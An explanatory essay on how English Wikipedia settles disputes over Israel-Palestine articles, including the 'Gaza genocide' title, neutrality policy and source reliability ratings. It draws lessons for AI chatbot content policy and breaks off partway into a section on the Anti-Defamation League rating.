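# What Wikipedia's disputes over Israel-Palestine articles teach AI content policy

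## How Wikipedia makes decisions, and why AI developers might learn from it

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and run. It launched in January 2001, and by December 2025 its English edition had around 7 million articles, according to *Wikipedia at 25*, a collection of statistics from the Pew Research Center (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026). Over the past decade, Wikipedia received about 508 million page views a day, roughly half of them on the English edition.

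Few subjects have given English Wikipedia as much trouble as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Editors were already arguing in the early 2000s about what to call its places, wars and killings, and since 2008 they have worked under special rules for the subject. Companies that build AI chatbots now have a version of the same problem. When someone asks a chatbot whether Israel's conduct in Gaza amounts to genocide, or what Hamas is, any answer requires choosing some words over others, and the developer has to decide in advance how the chatbot should answer. Wikipedia's attempts are useful to study largely because most of the edits, arguments and rulings are public, including the ones that went badly.

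### The path of an edit

During the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s, an editor created an article about the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank, calling it a "security fence". By the end of that day, the article also contained the phrase "apartheid wall". Each name implies a judgment about what the barrier is for. The article now has the plainer title "West Bank barrier". Suppose an editor today rewrites its opening sentence to bring back one of the loaded names.

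Wikipedia lets only accounts at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits edit its Israel-Palestine content. Their changes normally go live on saving, without prior approval. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit has presumed consensus until somebody disputes or reverts it. Consensus depends in principle on the quality of the arguments, and requires neither unanimity nor a majority vote.

On this article, another editor would soon revert the edit, which means restoring the earlier text. This is easy because the software keeps every past version. The first editor should then look for a compromise wording that addresses the objection. If someone reverts that too, the editors should discuss it on the talk page, the public discussion page attached to each article. Editors who keep reverting each other are edit warring, and administrators can block them for it even if they explain every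 revert.

On the talk page, editors are supposed to base their arguments on sources and site policy, above all the neutral point of view rule (NPOV), which requires articles to represent all significant views published by reliable sources, fairly and in proportion. "I just don't like it" is not a valid argument. A few like-minded editors can't agree to set a policy aside, because the wider community's agreement outranks theirs. So an editor who wants to use "security fence" has to show that reliable sources generally use the term, and opponents will cite sources that don't.

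Some disputes end there, when the parties compromise or one of them walks away. For the rest, Wikipedia's dispute resolution page lists several ways to bring in outsiders. If only two editors disagree, they can ask for a non-binding third opinion. Larger groups can go to the dispute resolution noticeboard, where volunteers moderate a discussion. The noticeboard has a poor record. Of 2,520 cases up to mid-2020, 237 were resolved, 149 failed, and 2,134 closed without any result.

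A more formal process is the request for comment (RfC), a structured public discussion to settle a question of content or policy. An editor posts a neutrally worded question on the talk page, such as which name the barrier article should use in its first sentence. A bot alerts editors who have signed up for such notices, and people who have never edited the article give their views, usually over about 30 days. English Wikipedia held more than 7,300 of these discussions in one seven-year period. Many went stale because experienced editors ignored them or because they grew so long and bitter that nobody wanted to close them.

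In the last step, an editor called the closer reads the finished discussion and states its outcome. The closer is often an administrator, though other experienced editors may do it, and should not have taken part in the discussion or in related disputes. Participants in an RfC often write "support" or "oppose" in bold, but the closer is meant to weigh their reasons in light of policy, not count votes. This leaves a lot to one person's judgment, and it means a smaller group with good sources can prevail over a larger one that offers only preferences.

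If the closer finds no consensus, the article normally keeps the text it had before the dispute began. However, editors often remove contentious material about living people, and a disputed title goes back to the last stable one. The general default probably matters a good deal for Israel-Palestine articles, because when two sides are evenly matched and neither will move, the earlier wording survives. This gives everyone a reason to fight hard over early versions. Editors may reopen any question, especially with new arguments or changed circumstances, but reopening one that the community has only just settled can count as disruption.

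### Who can decide what

Ordinary editors do almost all of this work. Anyone can become an editor, and many pages can be changed even without an account. Wikipedia counts an account as active if it has made at least one edit in the past 30 days. Seets and colleagues put the number of active accounts at more than 600,000 across all languages, with 45% of them on the English edition. That is roughly 270,000 people, most of whom edit lightly and never take part in an RfC.

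Administrators are volunteers too. They can block accounts, delete pages and protect a page so that only some people can edit it. Candidates face seven days of public questioning and voting, and most who get more than 75% support succeed. Wikipedia had 861 administrators in April 2024, according to its administrators page, or about one for every 300 active accounts. They may not use their tools in disputes they are involved in, and they have no special authority over content, so an administrator can stop two people from fighting over the barrier's name but can't choose the name for them.

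The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of 15 experienced editors, sits above them and makes binding rulings on conduct. It can bar people from a subject or the whole site and take away an administrator's powers. It does not settle content disputes or change policy.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, legally controls the site and is liable for it, so its decisions override any consensus among the volunteer editors. However, it generally leaves content to them.

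Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief. Plenty of people can punish bad behaviour, but if editors cannot agree on a sentence, nobody has the job of deciding which version is right. Under the test on the dispute resolution page, a disagreement is about conduct if it would end once a certain editor started behaving properly, and otherwise it is about content. The test works less well for sources than for insults, because an editor who misrepresents a source both breaks a conduct rule and puts something false into an article. The Times of Israel, in *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*, lists misrepresentation of sources among the misconduct in a January 2025 ruling on editing about the conflict. In *WikiProjects Israel and Palestine*, a set of interviews in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost, an administrator active in the topic distinguished this from merely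 reading a source badly. The administrator added that it is up to the community to judge whether a source is reliable.

### Why this conflict strains the system

Talk pages and RfCs depend on editors who disagree about a sentence but share some idea of what would settle it. Editors of articles on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict often lack such a shared standard, even for names. The Signpost describes fights over what title to use for a stretch of land, because choosing a Hebrew or an Arabic place name lends support to one historical account over another. Editors can attribute a disputed claim to whoever makes it, but this is harder with a title, because an article has only one and it appears without attribution.

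Disputes over names also involve disputed facts. In June 2024 Israeli forces raided the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza and freed four hostages, and many Palestinians died. English Wikipedia soon had two articles. One, about the "Nuseirat rescue operation", followed the official Israeli account. The other, about the "Nuseirat refugee camp massacre", relied on figures from the Gaza Health Ministry. An edit war led to limits on who could edit them. Editors did not merge the two until January 2025, when they settled the naming dispute by keeping both names in the title "Nuseirat rescue and massacre".

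Wikipedia's consensus system also rewards persistence, because the editors who turn up with arguments decide the outcome, and those who keep turning up are seldom indifferent. In 2004, a single discussion about whether to delete an article called "Occupation of Palestine" ran to 120 kilobytes of text, very roughly 20,000 words. Between 2006 and 2008, editors nominated "Allegations of Israeli apartheid" for deletion ten times. Separate volunteer groups look after Israel-related and Palestine-related articles, although most editors in the area do not seem to identify strongly with either. In The Signpost's interviews, one editor warned that people who edit only about this conflict are probably too emotionally involved to help, whatever their intentions. The administrator in the same interviews said the job takes dozens of hours of reading hundreds of thousands of words, and advised colleagues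 to step aside once they notice themselves forming a strong opinion.

Wars make all of these problems worse, because readers and new editors arrive just when reliable information is scarcest. The Times of Israel counts four arbitration cases on the conflict between 2008 and the 2025 ruling, often coinciding with outbreaks of violence. The Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza that followed set off the largest recent surge in activity. The article on the war was the 27th most visited of 2023, although it existed for less than three months of that year. Editors fought on talk pages over whether to use "genocide", "settler colonialism" and "apartheid regime".

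Wikipedia has responded to these disputes with regulation. It designates the conflict a contentious topic, which lets administrators impose restrictions faster and more widely than elsewhere. In 2021 the Haaretz journalist Omer Benjakob ranked it among the three most regulated areas of English Wikipedia. By mid-2025 the subject's warning template, *Arab Israeli Arbitration Enforcement*, appeared on about 5,400 pages. That is less than a tenth of one percent of the site's 7 million articles, yet the subject has taken up an outsized share of the Arbitration Committee's attention. Editors disagree about what this effort has achieved. When The Signpost asked for a good example of neutral collaboration, one editor named the article on the Gaza war, while another said they had never come across one in the topic.

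### What AI content policy consists of

AI content policy covers everything a developer does to shape what its model writes on a subject, for example when a user asks a chatbot about the same barrier.

The written part of the policy is the model specification, a developer's statement of how its AI model should behave. OpenAI publishes one as its Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. On a contested subject, a specification might require the model to describe the main positions, say who holds each one, and leave out its own opinions.

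A model does not always follow its written specification. It gets most of its habits from training and usually answers without consulting the specification, whereas a Wikipedia administrator might look up a policy before acting. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, including Wikipedia's articles. The developer then trains it on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers to bring its behaviour closer to the specification. Even after this training, a model whose specification calls for neutral names may still write "security fence" or "apartheid wall" because the user did.

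The system prompt and retrieval also affect the answer when a user asks a question. A system prompt is instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and the user usually does not see them. The developer or another business that has built a product on the model may write the prompt, and either can change it in minutes, whereas retraining takes far longer. Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked so that the model can base its answer on them. If the system fetches the Wikipedia article on the barrier, the answer may well use that article's name for it. If it fetches a government website or a campaign group's page, the answer may have a different slant.

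The remaining parts, evaluation and review, are checks. In an evaluation, the developer gives the model a prepared set of questions and scores the answers. In one kind, the paired-prompt test, the developer makes opposing requests, such as the best case for the barrier and the best case against it, and compares the answers. Review is slower. Reviewers read samples of real answers and users' complaints, then decide whether the fault lies in the specification, the training, the system prompt or the retrieved documents. Employees and contractors do much of this work, increasingly with help from other AI models, and outsiders see only what the company publishes.

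The main difference is that Wikipedia's rules produce one public text that many people edit, while a chatbot writes a new answer for each reader. Readers in Haifa and Ramallah who open the English article on the barrier at the same moment see the same opening sentence. Both can look up who wrote it, what it replaced and how editors argued over it, and they can join in if they qualify to edit the topic. If they ask a chatbot instead, their answers may differ because of the wording of their questions, something earlier in the conversation, or chance, and neither reader sees the other's answer. One company sets the rules for both answers.

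## The neutrality rule and the "Gaza genocide" article

Editors who argue over the name of the West Bank barrier, or over almost any other sentence about the conflict, appeal to the neutral point of view policy (NPOV). It was English Wikipedia's first written policy and dates from February 2001, a month after the site opened, according to Risker in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) lists it among the site's five pillars. The policy has since grown long, and most of it is more practical than its name suggests. An editor can follow it as a procedure for getting from a set of sources to the wording of a single sentence.

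### From sources to a sentence

An editor first collects what reliable publications have written about the subject (the community rates many of them) and notes which views appear. The editor leaves out any view that no reliable source has published, even if the editor could prove it correct.

The policy also covers how much weight to give each view. In 2003 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, offered a rule of thumb that is still in the policy. A majority view should be easy to support from standard reference works. A significant minority view should have prominent adherents whom an editor can name. A view with hardly any adherents does not belong, except perhaps in its own article. For this reason, the article on the Earth does not mention people who now believe it is flat.

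Due weight, the share of space and prominence a view gets, depends on word count, how high up the view appears, which pictures go with it and what is next to it. Editors are meant to judge a view's prominence by how widely reliable sources hold it, not by its popularity with the general public or among editors.

The editor then chooses between Wikipedia's voice, which means stating something as plain fact, and attribution, which means naming whoever makes the claim. Uncontested facts go in Wikipedia's voice. Opinions need attribution however many people share them. The policy's own example is about genocide. An article may report that a particular person called it the epitome of human evil, but may not call it evil in Wikipedia's voice. When reliable sources contradict each other about an assertion, editors should treat it as "seriously contested" and attribute it too. An article can therefore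 state as fact that Israel built a barrier in the West Bank, but if it says the barrier's purpose is to stop attackers or to take land, it should name who thinks so.

Attributing every claim to a source isn't a safe default either, because wording such as "According to the newspaper, the sky is blue" makes a settled fact look doubtful. The worst case is false balance, where a fringe view appears to have the same standing as a well-supported one. The policy's example is a sentence in which the Nazi hunter Simon Wiesenthal describes the Holocaust as a program of extermination and David Irving, a Holocaust denier, disputes the analysis. The sentence attributes each view to one person, so readers can't tell from it that almost every historian agrees with Wiesenthal.

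The rest of the neutrality rule is mostly about tone. Editors should prefer nonjudgmental words and be careful with "claimed", which, unlike "said", suggests disbelief. They should describe a dispute where it arises in the account rather than put one side's objections in a separate section, because readers may take the main text as true and the section as merely controversial. They should not use "many people think" in place of attribution, because it leaves out which people and how many.

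The neutrality policy is officially non-negotiable, so no other policy and no agreement among editors can override it. But editors still have to seek consensus on whether reliable sources contradict each other about a claim, and whether the contradiction is serious.

### The separate rules for titles

Wikipedia has separate rules for article titles because a title cannot attribute a view to its source. If reliable English-language sources widely use a name, editors may use it even if it implies a judgment, as with "Boston Massacre" and "Teapot Dome scandal". If the subject has no established name, editors must write a neutral description. For example, "Societal views on X" is better than "Criticisms of X". The policy also discourages titles that join two alternatives, such as "Derry/Londonderry". The article should use one name as its title and explain the other in the text.

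A lot therefore depends on whether a phrase counts as a name or a description, and "Gaza genocide" can be either. It would be acceptable as an established name for a subject, even if it sounded like a verdict. But a description of what Israel did would have to be neutral, and "genocide" is far from neutral.

### How "Allegations of genocide" became "Gaza genocide"

An editor created the article on 29 December 2023, less than three months into the war, as "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". The title was out of date by spring because the war had continued into 2024. On 3 May 2024 an editor opened a requested move, a discussion about renaming the article. The options were "Gaza genocide question", "Gaza genocide accusation" and "Gaza genocide". The discussion ran for over two months, and Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Gaza Genocide”* (2024) describes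 the arguments and the result.

Supporters of the plain title made two arguments. The first was that scholars agreed. Editors compiled a survey of expert opinion for the talk page, and supporters cited articles in the *Journal of Genocide Research*, a Holocaust historian who described a consensus among genocide scholars, and a human rights professor who described one among human rights lawyers. They also cited a Brookings Institution poll in which a third of Middle East scholars called Israel's actions genocide and another 41% called them "major war crimes akin to genocide". The poll is weak evidence for a consensus because only a minority chose "genocide" and the respondents were experts on the Middle East, not necessarily on genocide.

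Supporters of the title "Gaza genocide" made two arguments that did not depend on consensus. They said that it was the most common term in reliable sources and that a title does not assert that its subject exists, as with Wikipedia's article "Extraterrestrial life".

Opponents replied that many reliable sources disputed the accusation, so using "genocide" without a qualifier would break the rule against judgmental titles. They argued that a title with "question" or "accusation" would better describe the article's subject, which was a debate.

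The closer counted roughly 32 people for "Gaza genocide", 26 for "accusation" and 23 for "question". Many had backed both of the milder titles, and the closer later put the real division at about 31 to 27, or 53% for "Gaza genocide". Vote counts are not supposed to decide Wikipedia discussions, and the closer found a "rough consensus" for that title by weighing the arguments. Some opponents had written only that there was no genocide in Gaza, and the closer gave them less weight because that is a view about the war, not about sources or policy. The closer judged that the source analyses favouring "Gaza genocide" had been "contested but not convincingly rebutted", but found no consensus on whether the title was neutral.

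When asked to explain, the closer said that supporters generally saw the title as mentioning the phrase "Gaza genocide", which means talking about the phrase, while opponents saw it as using the phrase, which means asserting what it says. The distinction is sound, but it probably works less well for titles about atrocities than for a title like "Extraterrestrial life", which few readers would take as a claim that such life has been found. A reader who sees "Gaza genocide" in search results has little reason to suspect that editors are only mentioning the phrase.

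Most of the editors whom Jewish Journal interviewed disliked the decision. One objected that "whoever has the numbers decides what the scholarly consensus is", because the side with more people searching will find more sources. This weakness is real, because the volunteers who assembled the survey during the argument had no fixed list of scholars to check and no way to count those who had never published an opinion. An editor with experience of moderating the topic thought that the outcome was reasonable given the arguments, but that the move had not made Wikipedia any better and that a title such as "The Israel-Hamas war and genocide" would have avoided the problem.

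A challenge to the closer's decision failed, as did an attempt that September to change the title again.

### From an accusation to a statement of fact

When editors renamed the article, they kept its first sentence, which attributed the accusation that Israel was committing genocide to experts, governments, United Nations agencies and non-governmental organisations. Someone who read the title as the name of an accusation rather than a statement of fact could cite that sentence as proof that Wikipedia was not giving a verdict.

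The next dispute was over whether to add Gaza to the "List of genocides". Editors opened a request for comment (RfC) in July 2024, which Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Add Gaza Genocide to List of Genocides Article* covers in detail. The list's entry requirement had changed only that April. Before then, an event qualified only if scholars recognised it as genocide under the legal definition in the 1948 Genocide Convention, which requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Afterwards, recognition in "significant scholarship" was enough, whatever definition the scholars used.

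Opponents said that the accusation was too widely disputed for Wikipedia to state in its own voice, especially while the International Court of Justice had not ruled. The closer rejected this in September and wrote that the result was "not close". The closer held that courts and the UN did not decide such questions for Wikipedia, and was especially dismissive of one participant's preference for The Economist over "ideologically captured" academic fields. "We follow the scholars," the closer wrote. The closer conceded that the matter "remains contested" but found "a clear predominance of academics" who said that a genocide was taking place.

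A view's predominance determines how much weight it gets, but even a predominant view needs attribution if reliable sources seriously contest it. This distinction hardly mattered for the list, because an entry required only significant scholarship and the new one still began by reporting an accusation. It matters a great deal for a sentence that states genocide as fact. One editor, who defended the closer in comments to Jewish Journal, still thought the sourcing too thin for a statement in Wikipedia's voice. Others pointed to weak items in the survey of experts, including an international relations professor's interview with Anadolu Agency, a Turkish state-run outlet that Wikipedia considers generally unreliable on such subjects.

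The case for stronger wording grew over the following year. Amnesty International concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide. Two Israeli human rights organisations, B'Tselem and Physicians for Human Rights Israel, reached the same conclusion in July 2025, followed by the International Association of Genocide Scholars in August and a UN commission of inquiry in September.

By early November 2025, the article's first sentence had changed from reporting an accusation to defining the Gaza genocide as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction" of the Palestinian people by Israel. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) pointed out that the definition had no attribution. The argument about mentioning a phrase could not apply to this sentence, because it asserts that the genocide happened and was deliberate.

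The same change reached a much more prominent page a month later. Until 11 December 2025, the main article on Israel referred to "accusations" of war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. From that day, its opening section stated that Israel "began committing genocide" after the October 7 attacks. Editors had split about evenly over this, according to the Jewish News Syndicate report *In new change, main Wikipedia ‘Israel’ entry says Jewish state committing ‘genocide’*. A closer decided in favour of the new wording, and other editors challenged the decision. The edit was still in place when Heller reported on it for The Jerusalem Post in *Wikipedia's Israel page now unequivocally states Jewish state is 'committing genocide'*.

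As of late 2026, the "Gaza genocide" article still opens with a definition in Wikipedia's voice. Later in the first paragraph it lists who has recognised the genocide "in either a legal or scholarly sense". Further down, the opening section describes Israel and its supporters as holding that its actions are not genocide. It also describes an increasing consensus among genocide and international law scholars that they are, and a challenge to that consensus from some academics and countries. Readers learn that there is a dispute, and roughly who is in it, only if they read past the first sentence.

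### Wales's objection

On 28 October 2025, after a series of disputes, an administrator locked the article so that only administrators could edit it. The lock was to last until 4 November or until editors resolved their differences, according to *Wikipedia co-founder joins editing conflict over the Gaza genocide page*, a report by The Verge. Several news outlets wrongly reported that Wales had locked it. He could not have, because he no longer had an administrator's powers, as Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones (2025) explained in *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame*. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) carries a correction on this point.

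When a television interviewer asked Wales about the article while he was promoting a book about trust, he called it one of the worst he had seen in a very long time. On 2 November he posted a long statement on the article's talk page. He wrote that the article broke the neutrality policy by stating in Wikipedia's voice that Israel was committing genocide, "although that claim is highly contested". He quoted the clause under which editor consensus cannot override the policy.

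Wales also proposed that editors separate factual reporting on conduct and casualties from the question of how to classify that conduct legally, and that they change the article's opening. Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias* gives his suggested first sentence, which says that various governments, NGOs and legal bodies have either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description.

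This sentence has its own problems under the policy Wales was invoking, because editors are supposed to indicate the relative prominence of opposing views. It groups the bodies that made the finding with those that rejected it, so a reader cannot tell which is which or how evenly they are split. The article's old first sentence from 2024 at least made clear what kinds of body were accusing Israel. A better opening with attribution would name the UN commission and the scholars' association on one side and Israel and its allies on the other, and state where most specialists stand.

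The editors who replied to Wales were mostly hostile. An unpublished draft article for The Signpost quotes several of the exchanges, though Wales has warned that the draft could mislead readers about his views. The first editor to answer him called his statement a "bad faith read of the community", saying the wording came from dozens of hours of discussion and many RfCs. That fairly describes how consensus works, but it doesn't answer his point, because under the non-negotiable clause a careful process can still produce a sentence that breaks the policy.

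Another editor asked why Wikipedia should give the "obviously partisan opinions of commentators and governments" the same weight as those of largely impartial UN experts and human rights scholars. "Because that's what neutrality demands," Wales answered. He said that major governments, analysts and NGOs were debating the issue, and that Wikipedia's job was to document the debate without taking sides.

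Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, added a statement on 4 November that the article took one side in an ongoing dispute. He had left the project in 2002, and his view had little influence on editors. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reported that the community banned him in June 2026 after editors accused him of recruiting his social media followers to support an unrelated proposal. The Wikimedia Foundation distanced itself from Wales, calling him "one of hundreds of thousands of editors".

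On 15 December 2025 the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), an American Muslim civil rights organisation, sent the Foundation's trustees and Wikipedia's editors a letter that more than 40 groups had signed. CAIR's *Denial of Gaza Genocide by Wikipedia Founders* (2025) urged them to "reject and block" both founders' interventions, and called on the founders and trustees to disclose any outside pressure, including from Israeli officials. It listed the organisations and scholars who had found genocide, and compared Wales's approach to giving a hearing to Holocaust deniers and flat-Earth believers.

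The list of findings is the letter's strongest part, although the findings differ. Human Rights Watch, for instance, concluded that Israel had committed the crime against humanity of extermination and "acts of genocide", a narrower finding than Amnesty's. The comparison to flat-Earth belief is much weaker. Editors leave that belief out of the article on the Earth because almost nobody publishes it in a reliable source, whereas several governments and some academics reject the genocide finding in sources that Wikipedia accepts.

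The signatories also accused the founders of bypassing the normal editing process. Wales had posted an argument on a talk page, which is the normal process. But his fame got him worldwide press coverage within two days, an advantage no other editor in the discussion had.

### When is a claim "seriously contested"?

Wales and his critics were applying the same clause but differed over whose disagreement makes a claim contested. Wales took a claim to be contested when major governments, NGOs and analysts are arguing about it. His critics thought the test should be disagreement among the people and bodies who study the question, because governments have interests to protect.

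The policy's text mostly favours the critics. Editors must weigh views by their prominence in reliable sources, not among the public. If an accused government could make a crime "contested" by denying it, editors could almost never state as fact that a government had committed a crime. Turkey's government, for example, still rejects the word genocide for the mass killing of Armenians during the First World War. Governments' accusations do not decide the wording either, and disregarding them can lead to a milder title. The United States government declared in 2021 that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs, but in February 2024 editors renamed "Uyghur genocide" to "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" because, they said, too few sources used the stronger word.

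Waiting for a court would not work well either. South Africa brought its genocide case against Israel to the International Court of Justice in December 2023, and the court has issued interim orders but no final judgment. In November 2026, the court held a state responsible for committing genocide for the first time, in a case against Myanmar that The Gambia had filed seven years earlier. An encyclopedia that waited for such judgments would have to hedge about most of the genocides it lists.

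However, the critics' reading has two weak points. The first is that the policy refers to "reliable sources", which can include newspapers. Editors should prefer the most authoritative sources, so they have good reason to rank a peer-reviewed article above an editorial in The Economist. That preference is a weaker reason to ignore the general press when deciding whether a dispute exists.

The other is that, according to the article itself, some academics also reject the finding. If one dissenter were enough to require attribution, Wikipedia could state almost nothing as fact, and the word "seriously" is presumably in the policy to prevent this. But the policy sets no threshold, such as a tenth or a quarter of specialists, above which dissent counts as serious, and nobody has counted the specialists on Gaza in a way that both sides accept.

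The experts also use different definitions of genocide. Some apply the Genocide Convention, under which intent is the hardest element to prove, while others use broader sociological definitions. A "predominance of academics" can include both groups, and a flat statement in Wikipedia's voice hides the difference. With attribution, Wikipedia could say that a UN commission had found genocide under the Convention and that many scholars had reached the same conclusion using broader definitions. This seems the best argument for attribution, and it doesn't require giving governments a veto or pretending that expert opinion is evenly split. Attribution would also let the article report that most published expert opinion has moved towards a finding of genocide, which Wales's sentence would not.

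Wikipedia's practice offers some support to people who suspect a double standard. Its article on the accusation that Hamas committed genocide on October 7 still has "Allegations" in its title. The editor who had moderated the topic told Jewish Journal that this could be consistent if scholars apply the term "genocide" to one case and not the other. The treatment of China is harder to defend. According to JNS, editors on the China article's talk page resisted putting genocide near the top partly because the opening of a country's article is for "straight basics" and not for its crimes. That argument doesn't depend on how many scholars agree, and it would apply equally to the article on Israel.

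A true, well-sourced claim can also start a neutrality dispute. In February 2026 an editor added the word "blockaded" to the first sentence of the article on the October 7 attacks, to describe the Gaza Strip, where the attackers came from. The Jewish Press' *Outrage Over First Line of Wikipedia's Oct. 7 Entry* (2026) reported that the edit met little resistance until August, and that an RfC opened on 11 September was still running at the start of October. The editor who opened it called the blockade a defining feature of the subject and necessary context for non-specialist readers. An opponent wrote that "the word suggests justification" and might make readers imagine a complete stop to all food and supplies.

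Attribution would not help here. Writing "the Gaza Strip, which some sources describe as blockaded" would cast doubt on a fact that Israel does not hide. The dispute is about whether the fact belongs in the first sentence, where it reads as an explanation of the attack. The due weight rule applies, but it only partly settles the question. Editors can count how often good sources mention the blockade when introducing the attacks, but the count will depend on whether the editors look at histories of Gaza or news reports of that morning.

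### Two names in one title

Editors handled the two rival articles on the June 2024 Nuseirat raid differently, one about a "rescue operation" and the other about a "massacre". The neutrality policy forbids this arrangement, known as a point-of-view fork. If each side of a dispute can have its own article, neither has to deal with the other's sources, and a reader who finds one page may never learn that the other exists.

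In January 2025 editors merged the two as "Nuseirat rescue and massacre". A rescue and a massacre can both be parts of one event, so this title differs from the double titles that the policy discourages, which combine alternative names for the same thing, such as "Derry" and "Londonderry". Israeli troops freed hostages, and many people were killed around them. A title with only one of the words would leave out something most readers would consider essential.

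The merged title still isn't neutral in the way "West Bank barrier" is, because "massacre" is a judgment about the killing and the title makes it without attribution. Editors combined two loaded titles when they could have looked for a plain one such as "Nuseirat raid". Both groups can find their own word in the compromise, which is probably why it ended the fight over the name. The approach has limited use elsewhere because it only works when both descriptions can be true. "Gaza genocide and self-defence" would satisfy nobody, since each side thinks the other's word is false.

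### A standard for every language

English Wikipedia's neutrality policy applies only to that edition. Other language editions write their own, and some smaller ones have never written one. In March 2025 the Foundation set up a working group to standardise neutrality policies across all 342 language versions, according to *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025). The article presents the group as part of the Foundation's shift away from staying out of editorial matters. In April, The Signpost (2025) reported that participants in an early workshop wanted global standards and better ways for the editions to learn from each other, and that nobody had yet announced the initiative on English Wikipedia's neutrality noticeboard. Wales mentioned in his statement on Gaza that he was leading an NPOV working group, though he said he was writing in a personal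 capacity.

The group's proposal, published in June 2026, is only a few sentences long. Under it, articles should be "impartial and objective" and should summarise the information and points of view in reliable sources. Neither editor consensus nor any other policy can override neutrality. Each edition should adopt a written policy, give its editors guidelines or refer to the standard. Risker, a group member, explained that volunteers on small Wikipedias lacked the time and experience to write core policies. Many had just linked to English Wikipedia's, which is far too complicated for a young project. The proposal would change nothing on English Wikipedia, which already has everything in it.

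A short text that volunteers can easily translate is a clear improvement for a small edition with no policy, but it would not have helped with the "Gaza genocide" article. The text doesn't cover due weight, when a claim needs attribution, or titles, so Wales and his critics could both have accepted it and still disagreed.

Discussion of the proposal opened on 17 June and was due to close on 15 July. One editor who commented on Risker's article thought the exercise missed the point, writing that there is no neutral point of view and that consensus-building "often ends up as a vote", with different results in different languages. The editor also found it ironic that applying a standard exempt from consensus would still require consensus.

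## Deciding which sources may be used

Due weight depends on reliable sources, so editors have to agree on which sources are reliable. Some of the hardest arguments about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict are now over this question. A decision that a publication is unreliable can affect every article that cites it, while a dispute over one sentence affects only the article it appears in.

### How a source gets its rating

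Most publications have no formal rating. An editor who wants to cite one judges it under a guideline that sources should have independent publishers with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. If another editor objects and they can't settle the matter on the talk page, either can take it to the reliable sources noticeboard, a public page where editors discuss whether a source is good enough for a particular claim.

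When the same source keeps coming up, an editor may open an RfC on the noticeboard. It usually offers four options: generally reliable, additional considerations apply, generally unreliable, or deprecated, which means prohibited for most purposes. Participants choose an option and give reasons, ideally listing the source's errors and saying whether the publisher corrected them.

Editors record the closer's finding in the perennial sources list, a public table that dates from 2018. A source normally gets a row after one RfC on the noticeboard or two substantial discussions, and the row contains a rating, a short summary and links to the arguments. According to the introduction to *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, the list is an information page, not a policy, and covers only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly, so a publication's absence doesn't count against it. Under the instructions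 in a 2022 version, editors should read the summaries, and the original discussions if in doubt, because the coloured icons are less specific, though editors in a hurry will probably still go by the colour.

The process can go wrong. In 2019 editors deprecated a group of outlets associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, including the television channel 112 Ukraine. According to the list's entry for the channel, someone pointed out a year later that nobody had specifically discussed it. Editors then discussed the channel and rated it generally unreliable, which is milder than deprecated. They could trace and correct the mistake because the list links each rating to the discussion behind it.

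### What each rating permits

| Rating | What editors may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable (green) | Normally cite it for facts within its expertise | The New York Times, Al Jazeera, Amnesty International |
| Marginally reliable (yellow) | Decide case by case, because editors disagree about it or it needs extra care | National Review, Salon, China Daily |
| Generally unreliable (red) | Normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person | The Daily Wire, Daily Kos, NGO Monitor |
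| Deprecated | Use it only in narrow cases, such as uncontroversial statements about itself | Daily Mail, Occupy Democrats, Newsmax |
| Blacklisted | Nothing that requires a link, because the software rejects it | Natural News, Breitbart News |

Only blacklisting stops an editor from saving a link to a source, although news reports often call all of the lower ratings bans. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page describes blacklisting as a separate mechanism, mainly for spam. An editor who tries to save a link to a blacklisted site gets an error message, whereas the software accepts a deprecated source unless it is also blacklisted. Editors may still use deprecated sources for some purposes. Under the entry for Occupy Democrats, an American left-wing site, they can't cite it for facts but can cite it as evidence of its own opinions.

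Many ratings cover only part of a publication's output. Editors rate the New York Post as marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. The technology site CNET has a separate rating for each of three periods. Editors consider it generally reliable before October 2020, disagree about the two years after it changed owners, and consider it generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

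Editors are not supposed to lower a source's rating for political bias alone. In their first major discussion of Fox News, in 2010, they judged it biased but generally reliable. They became stricter about its coverage of politics and science in 2020, citing among other things its treatment of COVID-19 and its reports of Muslim "no-go zones" in British cities. By June 2024 they rated that coverage generally unreliable, while Fox's local stations were unaffected. When editors accept a biased source, they usually attribute its statements to it. They consider Salon biased or opinionated, for example, so its entry calls for attribution. An article on the conflict can likewise cite a newspaper with strong sympathies for either side, as long as the newspaper's reporting is accurate and the article presents its opinions as opinions.

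### The Anti-Defamation League decision

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is one of the oldest and best-known Jewish organisations in the United States. It monitors antisemitism and extremism and defends Israel. Until 2024 Wikipedia editors rated it generally reliable, with a note that some considered it biased on Israel and Palestine. In March 2024 an editor asked on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard whether that note was enough. The editor cited remarks by the ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, who had called the anti-Zionist group Jewish Voice for Peace "extremist" and compared it to the far right.

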